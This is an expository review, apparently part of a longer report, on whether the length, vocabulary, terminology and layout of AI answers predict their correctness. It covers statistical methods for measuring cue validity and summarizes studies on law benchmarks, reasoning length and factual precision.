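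Model B writes more than model A (500 words on average against 300) and is right more often (75% against 50%), so length is a positive cue between models. Both models write more on the hard question and are right less often there, so length is a negative cue between questions. Among one model's answers to one question, length does not predict correctness. The correlation between length and correctness across all 400 answers is 0.06, and an analyst who saw only that figure would conclude that length hardly matters.

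Published results differ in the same way. Average length and average score correlate at 0.78 across Manrique and colleagues' 15 models and at 0.71 across the 32 models in *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse within single models. Two small reasoning models answered each of many mathematics questions ten times. Harder questions drew longer outputs and more errors, and length correlated with accuracy at between −0.16 and −0.72. Among the ten outputs for each question, accuracy peaked somewhere between the shortest and the fourth-shortest and then fell. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also found more errors in models' longer responses to mathematics problems.

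The useful comparison depends on the grader's task. For someone marking one model's answers to a hundred questions, it is between answers to different questions. For someone picking the best of five drafts from one model, it is between answers to the same question. When a grader chooses between two models' answers to the same question, the answers differ both by model and by chance. Manrique and colleagues' 11,055 answers include only one per model for each question, so they can't be used to study how length relates to correctness among one model's drafts.

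### Coding the cues

A cue has to be something graders can see. Su and colleagues counted the tokens of the models' reasoning, which many products hide from the reader, so their correlations may not apply to the length of the final answer. Beyond that, most surface cues are easy to count and easy to count badly:

| Cue | How to code it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words in the answer as graders see it | Including hidden reasoning or a repeated question |
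| Rare words | Words per 100 that fall outside a list of common words | Treating names and places as sophisticated vocabulary |
| Domain terms | Terms per 100 words from a glossary that the analyst fixes in advance | Counting terms that the question itself supplied |
| Headings and lists | Number of headings, share of words in lists | Counting formatting symbols that graders see as layout |
| Readability | A formula that uses the length of words and sentences | Treating a list without full stops as one sentence |

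The readability mistake can be enormous. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the school grade needed to read a text as

0.39·(words per sentence) + 11.8·(syllables per word) − 15.59

If the software treats a 100-word list of five items as one sentence instead of five, the first term of the Flesch-Kincaid grade formula rises from 7.8 to 39. The list formatting alone then adds about 31 years to the schooling the text seems to require.

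Other studies offer longer lists of cues. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) add the share of distinct words, the depth of sentence structure and the frequency of hedges, and have a language model score style, wording and format. Laubrock's 34 cues for the chat messages included features that students had named as typical of AI writing. An analyst can likewise ask graders which features they notice and add those to the list, even though the research on stated and actual priorities suggests that graders misjudge how much each feature sways them.

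A language model can also code features that are hard to count. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used one to apply a codebook of 45 yes-or-no cues to 1,000 European human rights decisions. Yes-or-no questions with written definitions are safer than asking coders to rate "style", because their ratings may be influenced by whether the answer seems right. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar effect when they paired some outputs with the wrong prompt. Annotators reported more factual errors in those outputs, although they were told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Coders should therefore not know which answers are correct, and a second coder should repeat a sample.

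Word lists may measure topic instead of style. In Manrique and colleagues' benchmark, free-text answers averaged 0.45 for correctness in markets law and 0.31 in administrative law. A list full of administrative terms would predict wrong answers there only because administrative law was the harder subject. Such measures can also fail on new material. In Laubrock's study, a classifier trained on word frequencies to tell AI news from human news did worse than chance on the chat messages, tending to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI ones.

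The analyst can correct this by subtracting each question's average count from the count for each of its answers, so that an answer to a question about dialysis is compared only with other answers to that question. Doing so removes the comparison between questions, so the analyst should also keep the original counts.

### Choosing the statistics

The obvious measure of cue validity is the correlation r between the cue and correctness, which is also what the lens model equation works with. But r depends on how many answers are wrong. Let d be the standardized difference, meaning the gap between the cue's average in right and wrong answers, divided by its standard deviation within each group. If a share p of the answers is right, then

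r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

As errors become rarer, 1/(p(1 − p)) grows and r shrinks, even if the cue separates right from wrong exactly as well as before. With d = 0.8:

| Answers that are right | r | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.71 |

If half the human answers in a study are right and 95% of the AI answers are, a cue can seem to lose more than half its validity in the AI answers just because fewer of them are wrong. The analyst should therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer shows more of the cue than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless cue and below 0.5 for a reversed one, and it doesn't depend on the share of right answers. (The 0.71 assumes that the cue is normally distributed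 with the same spread in both groups.) The AUC is better for comparing a cue across sets of answers, while r shows how much the cue helps in one set.

*KAIO* (2025), a collection of hard Korean questions, compares the output length of right and wrong responses within each model. Right responses tended to be longer for GPT-5 (a standardized difference of 0.59) and Qwen3-32B (1.27), but most of the other models showed no detectable difference.

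A thousand answers from a model that is right 95% of the time include only 50 wrong ones, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate the AUC. Weller and Barkett balanced a set of 1,000 credit decisions, 70% of them favourable, by drawing 300 favourable and 300 unfavourable ones. An analyst can balance right and wrong answers the same way, but r in the balanced sample will be too high for the answers graders actually see and has to be converted back with the formula above. When the criterion is a matter of degree, such as the share of correct claims, it is better not to reduce it to right and wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues include such splits among the flaws that distort lens model results, and splitting a normally distributed score at its median lowers correlations by about a fifth.

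Weak cues also require large samples. A standard transformation of r, the inverse hyperbolic tangent (atanh), has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n answers. To have an 80% chance of telling a correlation from zero at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

n = 3 + (2.80 / atanh(r))²

which gives about 780 answers for r = 0.10. To tell a correlation of 0.40 in human answers from one of 0.10 in AI answers takes about 150 of each.

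These numbers assume independent answers, but ten answers to the same question are not independent. Pooling them multiplies the required number by roughly 1 + 9·ρ_c·ρ_e, where ρ_c and ρ_e are the shares of the variance in the cue and in correctness that lie between questions. If those are 0.5 and 0.4, the 780 answers become about 2,200. A comparison between models has only one data point per model, so with 15 models a study can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.67 or stronger. Manrique and colleagues compared 15 models and found that those whose answers an AI judge rated as more relevant tended to be less correct, but the correlation of −0.46 could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Across individual answers, the correlation was 0.08.

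For one model's answers, a single regression can keep the other two comparisons apart:

logit P(correct) = β_0 + β_Q·X̄_q + β_A·(X_qi − X̄_q) + u_q

X_qi is the cue's value in answer i to question q, and X̄_q is its average over all the model's answers to that question. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of being correct. β_Q is the cue's association with correctness across questions, β_A is its association among answers to the same question, and u_q gives each question its own baseline difficulty. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), which tests how response length affects people's ability to catch a model's errors, also uses a baseline for each question.

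With many cues and few answers, a regression will find patterns in noise. Laubrock's 34 cues seemed to predict authorship in 300 chat messages with R_e = 0.56, but 34 columns of random numbers would have reached about 0.34. When he used cross-validation, fitting the regression on part of the data and testing it on the rest, R_e fell to 0.40. With 15 cues and 1,600 hotel reviews, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.55. In a cue study, all answers to a question should be in either the fitting data or the test data, not divided between them, or the regression can score well by using patterns specific to that question.

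Overlapping cues remain a problem even with cross-validation. If word count and number of headings correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each one's weight is 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and the larger weight could switch from one cue to the other in a slightly different sample. Weller and Barkett used ridge regression, which stabilizes the weights by penalizing large ones. But it tends to split the weight between overlapping cues and can't show which one matters. Reporting each cue's individual correlation beside its weight in the joint regression at least makes the overlap visible. In the Colombian answers, models that wrote denser prose seemed to be more correct, but the relationship was no longer clear once Manrique and colleagues controlled for length.

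## Length and detail as signs of a correct answer

Some studies find that longer answers are more often correct, while others find that a model makes more mistakes the more it writes. Most of this conflict comes from differences in which answers the studies compared and whether their scoring penalized omissions, errors, or both.

### Models that write more score higher

The 15 models in the Colombian law benchmark averaged between 72 words per free-text answer (Qwen2.5 72B) and 150 (Claude Opus 4.5), and models that wrote more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.78. Across all 11,055 individual answers, Manrique and colleagues found a much weaker correlation of 0.21, and question format contributes to it. Their prompts asked for three to five sentences on narrow questions and a four-part analysis on open ones. Answers to the narrow questions averaged 91 words and scored 0.364,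 while answers to the open questions averaged 308 words and scored 0.475.

The automatic score could itself favour longer answers. Three quarters of it is a measure called F1, and the rest is similarity in meaning to an expert's reference answer. Ragas' *Answer Correctness*, the documentation of the scoring software, gives the formula:

F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5·(FP + FN))

TP is the number of statements that appear in both the model's answer and the reference, FP the number that appear only in the model's answer, and FN the number that appear only in the reference. Suppose the reference makes ten statements. An answer with three statements, all in the reference, gets 3/(3 + 3.5) = 0.46. An answer with ten statements, six in the reference and four wrong, gets 6/(6 + 4) = 0.60, so it scores higher despite its four errors. But if the reference contains only one fact, an answer that gives just that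 fact gets 1, and an answer that adds four other true statements gets 0.33.

By the formula, adding a statement raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of matching the reference is greater than half the current F1. The Colombian answers had an average total score of 0.373, so their average F1 can't have been above 0.50. A typical answer would therefore have gained from any extra statement with a better than one-in-four chance of matching, though few lawyers would want to read an answer written that way.

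Still, the scoring can't explain the whole pattern. On the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, a model gets credit only for choosing the right option, however much it writes. The models ranked in almost the same order on these questions as on the free-text ones (a correlation of 0.94). Combined with the 0.78 correlation between average length and free-text score, this implies that average length and multiple-choice accuracy correlate at about 0.5 or more, so the models that wrote more also tended to know more law.

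*Legal Research Bench* found a similar correlation, about 0.7 across 13 models, although an answer passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. These criteria mostly list what a correct answer must contain, so the benchmark mainly penalizes omissions. An answer can pass with an unnecessary false sentence, as long as the sentence doesn't come with an invalid citation. *Legal Research Bench* attributes the correlation to capability rather than length itself. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest pass rate, 40.0%, with about 990 words per answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 38.5% with about 2,320. The lawyers' own reference answers averaged 536 words. In a small sample of questions, the models' extra length was largely headings, background, and step-by-step discussion of legal requirements that nobody disputed.

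*AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which tests whether models correct misinformation in high-risk fields, found that larger models within a family were generally more accurate and often gave shorter answers. But answers under 200 characters tended to be less accurate, probably because they were too short to correct the false premise.

### A single model makes more mistakes as it writes more

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the same model writes at greater length, which comparisons between models can't show. They had GPT-4o write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and varied only the length they asked for, from 100 to 500 words. A program split each text into single facts and looked for support for each one on Wikipedia, then through Google if it found none there. On a test set of 786 facts,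 the program agreed with the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time.

In the biographies, factual precision (the share of facts with support) fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has about 4.8 times as many correct facts as a 100-word one and 8.6 times as many errors.

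Zhao and colleagues used the biographies to test three explanations for the decline. One was that early errors cause later ones. After an error, the next fact was only slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), and they detected no link to facts further on. They also put mistakes into the opening sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue. The mistakes lowered the opening sentence's precision from 97% to 83%, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%).

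Having more text before a passage did not by itself make the passage less accurate in a test of GPT-4o. The model wrote 200 words on a person's career after a section of 100 to 500 words on the person's early or personal life. The career section's precision stayed near 92.5% regardless of the first section's length.

The remaining explanation was what they call facts exhaustion, in which the model uses up the facts it can recall reliably and continues with less reliable ones. They compared 400-word texts about one part of a person's life with 400-word texts split between two parts. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics. For early life and personal life, for example, it was 85.4% with both topics against 82.5% with one. Because the texts were equally long, the difference most likely comes from how many facts the model needed for each topic.

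The explanation is convincing for biographies, though perhaps incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o's 100-word biography of an Indian judge dates his time as chief justice from February 2010, while the 200-word version wrongly puts his promotion in 2009. The model did not lack this fact, since it gave a better date in the shorter version. The study also covers only one model, which apparently wrote from memory. A model that can search for more facts when it runs out may show a smaller decline.

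*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that models were more accurate early in a long output than later, and that later correctness depended strongly on whether the earlier content was correct. Corrupting the earlier content did more harm than correcting it did good. Early errors may matter more in some kinds of answer than in others. A wrong date of birth hardly affects an account of someone's career, but a wrong estimate of kidney function affects every dose calculated from it.

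Models can also add unsupported detail. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models edited doctors' replies to patients to make them more empathetic. When the original was under 200 characters, the edited version contained on average 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts, depending on the model. For most models, precision was 12 to 23 points lower on these short replies than on long ones. But Gemini-2.5-Flash's precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length, so the same amount of added detail can be much riskier from one model than another.

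### Completeness and freedom from error

A longer answer can be more complete and contain more errors at the same time. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and a long one makes 30 claims, each with an 85% chance. (The drop is steeper than Zhao and colleagues found, which makes the effect easier to see.) Which answer is better depends on the rubric:

| What the rubric measures | Short answer | Long answer | Better |
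|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correct claims | 9.5 | 25.5 | Long |
| Number of wrong claims | 0.5 | 4.5 | Short |
| Share of claims that are correct | 95% | 85% | Short |
| Chance of no error at all | 60% | 0.8% | Short |
| F1, if the reference makes 30 claims | 0.48 | 0.85 | Long |
| F1, if the reference makes 10 claims | 0.95 | at most 0.50 | Short |

The F1 rows assume that each correct claim matches a different claim in the reference until the reference has none left to match. The chances of no error are 0.95¹⁰ and 0.85³⁰, which assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster in certain answers, more of the long answers will have none. For example, if half the long answers are on familiar topics where each claim is 99% likely to be right, and half are on obscure ones where each is 71% likely to be right, the average is still 85%, but about 37% of the long answers contain no error.

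A rubric can also give a point for each correct claim and deduct c points for each wrong one. The long answer has 16 more correct claims and 4 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if c is less than 4. A wrong entry in a list of research ideas may waste little more than the time it takes to discard it, so c can be small there, but for a dosing schedule c could be in the hundreds.

The studies conflict largely because they differ in what they measure and which models they compare. The two law benchmarks reward answers for covering what the experts covered, and they compare models that differ in legal knowledge. Zhao and colleagues measured only the share of facts that were correct in texts from one model, so a brief biography would not score lower for leaving out most of a person's life.

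### Long and short attempts at the same question

Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, collected 20 attempts per question from four reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They compared the accuracy of the attempt with the shortest working, one chosen at random, and the one with the longest working:

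| Model | Competition mathematics: shortest / random / longest | Graduate-level science: shortest / random / longest |
|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% / 47.7% / 28.9% | 69.1% / 65.1% / 57.6% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% / 55.5% / 37.8% | 64.7% / 62.5% / 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% / 68.9% / 56.7% | 64.7% / 63.7% / 54.5% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% / 78.2% / 58.9% | 75.8% / 76.2% / 63.1% |

The longest attempt did worst in every case. Choosing the shortest helped much less, and for R1-670B it made no real difference on the science questions. Very long working is therefore a stronger sign of a wrong answer than short working is of a correct one. The models also used up to 2.9 times as much working on hard questions as on easy ones, so a grader can't use the same length cut-off for every question.

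*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) examined why shorter working tends to be more accurate. The study took 16 attempts per question from each of ten models and subtracted each question's average length. For most models, shorter working still went with higher accuracy, especially on harder mathematics problems, while easier ones gave mixed results. The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors more consistently than length did, and removing those lines from wrong attempts raised accuracy substantially. Abandoned lines therefore seem to cause errors in the reasoning that follows them, a kind of error propagation that Zhao and colleagues hardly found in biographies. Su and colleagues suggest that longer working may also be less accurate because a model that has already found the right answer risks introducing mistakes by continuing.

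A long solution is a stronger warning sign for some models than for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short solutions and fell to 44.4% in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its best. This comparison mixes easy and hard problems, so difficulty probably explains part of DeepSeek-R1's fall.

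How well length indicates correctness also varies by subject. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), output length separated right from wrong answers very well on one set of mathematics problems, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.93 for all eight models. It worked equally well for models with and without special training in reasoning. On a different kind of material, however, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 in every model, and no other signal measured transferred so poorly. A grader who has learned to distrust long solutions in algebra has little reason to distrust long tax opinions. Much of this research also measures the length of the models' working rather than that of the final answer.

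### Extra length raises readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of length on readers from any link between length and correctness. They had a model answer a question, then explain that same answer at different lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it. The researchers also varied the stated level of certainty. They showed each question about equally often in every version, so length did not indicate whether an answer was correct.

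The 179 participants, mostly not experts in the subjects, estimated the probability that each answer was right. They were least confident after the nine-word version, more confident after a short explanation, and most confident after a long one. But the longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures are probably low because the stated certainty often didn't match the model's real confidence. With the models' ordinary explanations, a separate group of participants reached about 0.59 to 0.60.

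A specialist might do better, because a longer explanation gives her more steps to test. These participants could seldom test those steps. On the multiple-choice questions, their own answers were no more accurate than the model's. Those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were no better at judging the model's answers, although a self-rating is a poor measure of professional training.

Longer explanations may help people spot wrong answers, up to a point. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, 24 professionals judged explanations of 42 to 150 words. They recognized an estimated 54% of the wrong ones when the explanation was medium length, against 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. But the study had only seven wrong explanations, so each figure rests on two or three questions. The researchers also put every error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so the two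 didn't match, which may have made these errors easier to spot than real ones.

### When a grader can use length

Preferring longer answers could make a grader's scores more accurate when the answers come from both strong and weak models and the rubric rewards coverage. It is less clear that this would help under a rubric that penalizes every false statement, since the law benchmarks don't test that. When one model attempts the same mathematics problem several times, unusually long working is a reason to check that attempt more closely.

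An answer's length doesn't indicate whether its conclusion is right if that length comes from a word limit, a product setting, or an explanation the model added after settling on its answer. Even where length predicts coverage, a grader with a list of required points can count them directly. An answer that makes nine of ten required points in 300 words is as complete as one that makes the same nine in 900.

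When a rubric requires answers to be error-free, length mainly affects how much a grader can conclude from a few checks. Suppose the pharmacologist has time to check two claims, picks them at random, and finds both correct. If the errors are independent, the 10-claim answer from the earlier example then has a 66% chance of containing no errors, and the 30-claim answer has a 1% chance.

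## Vocabulary, terminology and organization as signs of a correct answer

Long and unusual words, technical terms, headings, numbered steps and a coherent argument all make an answer look expert. Researchers have measured vocabulary on a large scale, but in scientific papers rather than AI answers. There is less evidence on terminology and organization, and most of it is indirect.

### Vocabulary in scientific papers

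In human writing, work that readers think is good tends to have richer vocabulary, as in the school essays Page studied. Lin and colleagues found that abstracts in journals with higher impact factors have denser vocabulary and simpler sentences. Their data also show that social science abstracts have plainer vocabulary than those in other domains, and that abstracts in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* have become denser since 1950. Comparisons that mix fields or years can therefore mislead, because they partly measure field and year.

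Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether the relationship holds when researchers write with AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). For the vocabulary test, they used papers posted since the start of 2023: 177,880 on arXiv, 58,958 on bioRxiv and 31,959 on SSRN. A paper counted as successful if it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

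They measured the complexity of each abstract by reversing the sign of a standard readability score, Flesch Reading Ease:

complexity = 1.015·(words per sentence) + 84.6·(syllables per word) − 206.835

Ten more points mean about 12 more syllables per 100 words, or sentences about ten words longer.

To identify papers written with AI, the researchers took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They used the word frequencies in the two versions to estimate the share of AI-modified sentences in any later abstract. They classed a paper as AI-assisted if that share was above 10%.

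Complexity went with publication in unassisted papers and against it in assisted ones. The table gives the change in the odds of publication for each ten-point rise in complexity, calculated from the published coefficients (rounding could shift each figure by up to a point):

| Repository | Unassisted | Assisted | Unassisted, same month and field | Assisted, same month and field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
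| arXiv | +4% | −9% | +2% | −2% |
| bioRxiv | +2% | −4% | +2% | −2% |
| SSRN | +8% | −5% | +6% | −3% |

These effects are small. The largest change in the table would lower a paper's chance of publication from 50% to about 48%. Assuming that complexity has a standard deviation of 15 points, every AUC is between 0.46 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. So vocabulary was already a poor guide to merit among professional researchers writing without AI.

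Most of the negative association between complexity and publication on arXiv disappears after controlling for month and field. A preprint posted in May 2024 had only weeks to get published, and some fields publish faster than others. If the late or slow papers also had more complex abstracts, complexity would seem to count against publication even if it were unrelated to merit. The difference in this association between assisted and unassisted papers remains statistically significant in all three repositories. But on bioRxiv and SSRN the standard errors are large enough that the true association in assisted papers could be zero, so there is better evidence there that the cue weakened than that it reversed.

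A second test avoids the problem of time by using the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, which all had the same deadline in September 2023. The conference publishes every referee's rating on a scale from 1 to 10. Ten more points of complexity were associated with a rating 0.05 higher in unassisted papers and 0.03 lower in assisted ones. So the reversal doesn't depend on late papers having too little time, although 0.03 is tiny given that the ratings for papers marginally below and marginally above the acceptance threshold are a full point apart.

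Long words account for most of the pattern. Syllables per word alone produced the same reversal, while sentence length alone produced a much weaker difference between the two groups. Present-participle clauses, such as "suggesting a new mechanism", and promotional words also reversed. The participle clauses were more common in assisted arXiv abstracts than in the others (1.08% against 0.48%). Promotional words made up 1.64% of the assisted abstracts and 0.97% of the others.

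### Whether the reversal applies to AI answers

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak science, but their criterion can't quite establish this. Publication and referees' ratings are human judgments, so their correlation with complexity partly reflects how referees react to the language itself. If referees had learned to recognize and distrust AI prose, complex papers written with AI would have done worse even if the science was sound. This is plausible because AI text has typical features, such as participial clauses and promotional words. Referees may also have changed the weight they give to complex words in general. Ruling out these explanations would require checking the papers' methods and results independently of the referees.

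Authors also chose whether to use AI. At a complexity score of zero, and after adjusting for month and field, assisted papers had 21% lower odds of publication than unassisted ones on arXiv, 8% lower on bioRxiv and 18% lower on SSRN. A ten-point change in complexity makes far less difference. After adopting AI, authors also posted 36% to 60% more preprints than similar authors who had not adopted it, so they may have spent less time on each. If authors with weak results relied most on AI for their wording, that alone would link complex wording to weak papers. Differences in language background could also contribute. Kusumegi and colleagues compared complexity separately for authors with Asian and with White names, but did not repeat the test of the reversal for each group.

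Detecting AI use adds further uncertainty. The detector's estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, on a sample of arXiv papers, but only at 0.15 to 0.30 with those of another academic method. Authors who edit AI text heavily can escape detection and be counted as unassisted. The detector also relies on word frequencies in the abstract, the same text used to calculate the complexity score. Among flagged papers, a more complex abstract may therefore simply be one in which AI wrote more of the sentences. A detector built on another version of GPT-3.5 gave qualitatively similar results, which suggests that the choice of model doesn't explain the reversal, but that detector also relies on word frequencies.

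The most likely cause of the reversal, if it is real, is that authors with weak results used borrowed prose to cover them. That cause is absent when a model writes the whole answer, so a reversal in AI answers would need another cause, such as training on human approval. The papers also predate reasoning models. The study gives graders a reason to stop rewarding long words, but little reason to mark answers down for using them.

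The Colombian law benchmark comes closer to the grader's situation because it scores AI answers for correctness. Its apparent link between dense prose and correctness rests on Spanish readability formulas that depend mostly on sentence length. After Manrique and colleagues controlled for answer length, the correlation had a magnitude of 0.31 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). With only 15 models, the result can't rule out a moderate link. It also leaves open whether rare words predict correctness, and whether a single model is right more often when its prose is denser. Neither this study nor the one on preprints tests whether vocabulary predicts correctness within one model's answers, which a grader marking a single model would need to know.

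### Using a term and using it correctly

A grader can see at a glance that an answer uses a technical term, but she has to check the content to tell whether it uses the term correctly. In human writing, the presence of a term is probably a fair sign that it is used correctly, because people tend to avoid terms they don't understand.

Suppose an answer on kidney dosing gives a laboratory's estimate of 50 ml per minute as the patient's "creatinine clearance". Laboratories scale this estimate to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres, but the patient's is 1.4, so her unscaled rate is only about 40. If the dosing table halves the dose below 45, the answer recommends twice the right amount. Yet "creatinine clearance" is a real term that belongs in the discussion, and a specialist skimming the page would welcome it.

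An invented example shows what this does to validity. Assume that answers are right 80% of the time when they use a key term correctly and 20% of the time otherwise, whether they misuse the term or leave it out:

| | Human answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that use the term | 60% | 98% |
| Of these, answers that use it correctly | 90% | 70% |
| Correlation between using the term and being right | 0.53 | 0.12 |
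| Correlation between using it correctly and being right | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Correct use of the term keeps nearly all of its validity in AI answers, but the term's mere presence loses most of it, mainly because almost every AI answer contains the term. Even if the AI answers used it correctly 90% of the time, as the human ones do, the correlation for its presence would still be only 0.17.

How often misuse occurs is harder to establish. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can apply the concepts they define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to recognize examples of each concept, produce examples under given constraints, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept.

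The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They also misclassified about 27% of the examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues explain why a correct definition can be good evidence that a person understands a concept but poor evidence that a model does. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of predictable ways, so an examiner can pick a few questions that nobody with one of those misunderstandings would answer correctly. They call such a set of questions a keystone, and they treat giving a correct definition as one. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, it may pass the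 keystone and still misapply the concept.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Any teacher has met students who can recite a definition but can't apply it, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than the argument suggests. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have much lower error rates.

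More recent models still have trouble judging exact definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each, deleting a qualifying phrase from 2,678 and replacing key words with related ones in the other 1,940. All five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, were much better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting true ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Most of the models tended to look for faults, or even invent them, but Claude Opus 4.6 often accepted a definition after noticing a problem with it.

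This is less damaging than it sounds, because a specialist might also reject the standard's definition of a hyperparameter. It describes a variable that sets the structure of a neural network and how it is trained, but other kinds of model have hyperparameters too. Some of the falsified versions also read awkwardly, so they would be easy to reject without knowledge of the subject. Ejaz and colleagues suggest that a model that accepts wrong definitions is likely to misuse the terms later, but their experiment covers only judging definitions, which is a different task from using terms in an answer.

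*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had AI systems write judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The evaluation rated legal terminology, vocabulary and style separately from the legal provisions used and the logic of the argument. None of the systems produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. Some cited statutes that do not exist, and others applied valid provisions to unrelated points. Yet at first glance the judgments looked formally correct and well written, even to the expert jury.

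Such a case shows that good legal language can accompany bad law and mislead specialists for a while. It can't show how strongly terminology predicts correctness, because every judgment failed and estimating that relationship requires some correct answers too.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) analyses experts' comments on 104 AI answers to the exam's writing section. When the prompt contained example answers, experts complained about missing or incorrect statutes in 11 of 32 answers. When the researchers also supplied the correct statutes, that fell to 6 of 36. But complaints that an answer applied the law weakly to the facts hardly changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. With so few answers, chance could explain even the drop in complaints about statutes. Still, the results fit the Polish result, since an answer can name the right law without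 showing why it decides the case.

A position paper, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), makes the same distinction for legal claims in general. It argues that sounding plausible or citing a genuine source doesn't make a claim reliable, and proposes judging claims by their legal warrant. A grader can apply this to terminology by checking whether a term affects the argument. For example, "creatinine clearance" is decorative if replacing it with "kidney function" wouldn't change the dose, but if the dose depends on which measure the answer means, the term is a claim the grader can check.

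None of these studies counts correct and incorrect uses of technical terms in a large set of complete answers and compares the counts with independently established correctness. They therefore do not measure how well terminology predicts a correct answer, though there are good reasons to expect correct use of terms to predict it better than their presence alone.

### Headings, lists and numbered steps

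Good organization has long impressed people who grade writing, as it did in Freedman's experiment with rewritten essays. The experiment is evidence that graders use organization as a cue, but not that the cue signals correctness, because the essays had no right answers.

The Japanese study offers an indirect test of this for AI answers. When the prompt contained no example answers, experts objected to the format of 10 of 36 answers, for instance because they were written in fragmentary bullet points. When it contained examples, they objected to the format of 2 of 32. Complaints about weak application to the facts changed little, from 13 of 36 to 10 of 32. Adding examples made the answers look much more like proper exam scripts but did not clearly improve how they applied the law. A grader comparing the two batches who took the better format as a sign of better reasoning would have been wrong,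 or at best slightly right.

The researchers counted only remarks that experts chose to make, so an answer that drew no complaint about its format may still have been poorly formatted. They had comments for only 104 of 189 answers, and experts may have commented on some kinds of answer more than others. Most importantly, the figures compare prompts. Better organized answers to the same prompt might still be right more often, but the study does not report whether they were.

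Layout varies for several reasons. A company may instruct its model to use headings in every answer, in which case headings don't help a grader tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A model may use lists when a question asks for several items, so a link between lists and correctness may reflect how hard those questions are. Or a model may set out its steps clearly when it has a complete solution and less clearly when it doesn't. Only this last kind of variation would help a grader choose between answers to the same question. An analyst would have to look for it with the prompt held fixed, because asking for headings in half the answers would only show whether the instruction changes the model's accuracy.

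Feng and colleagues found the closest thing to a positive result, a link between abandoned lines of reasoning and errors. But this link concerns the models' working, and a model can follow rambling work with a neat summary in numbered steps. A grader who is shown only the summary can't see the disorder that would have warned her.

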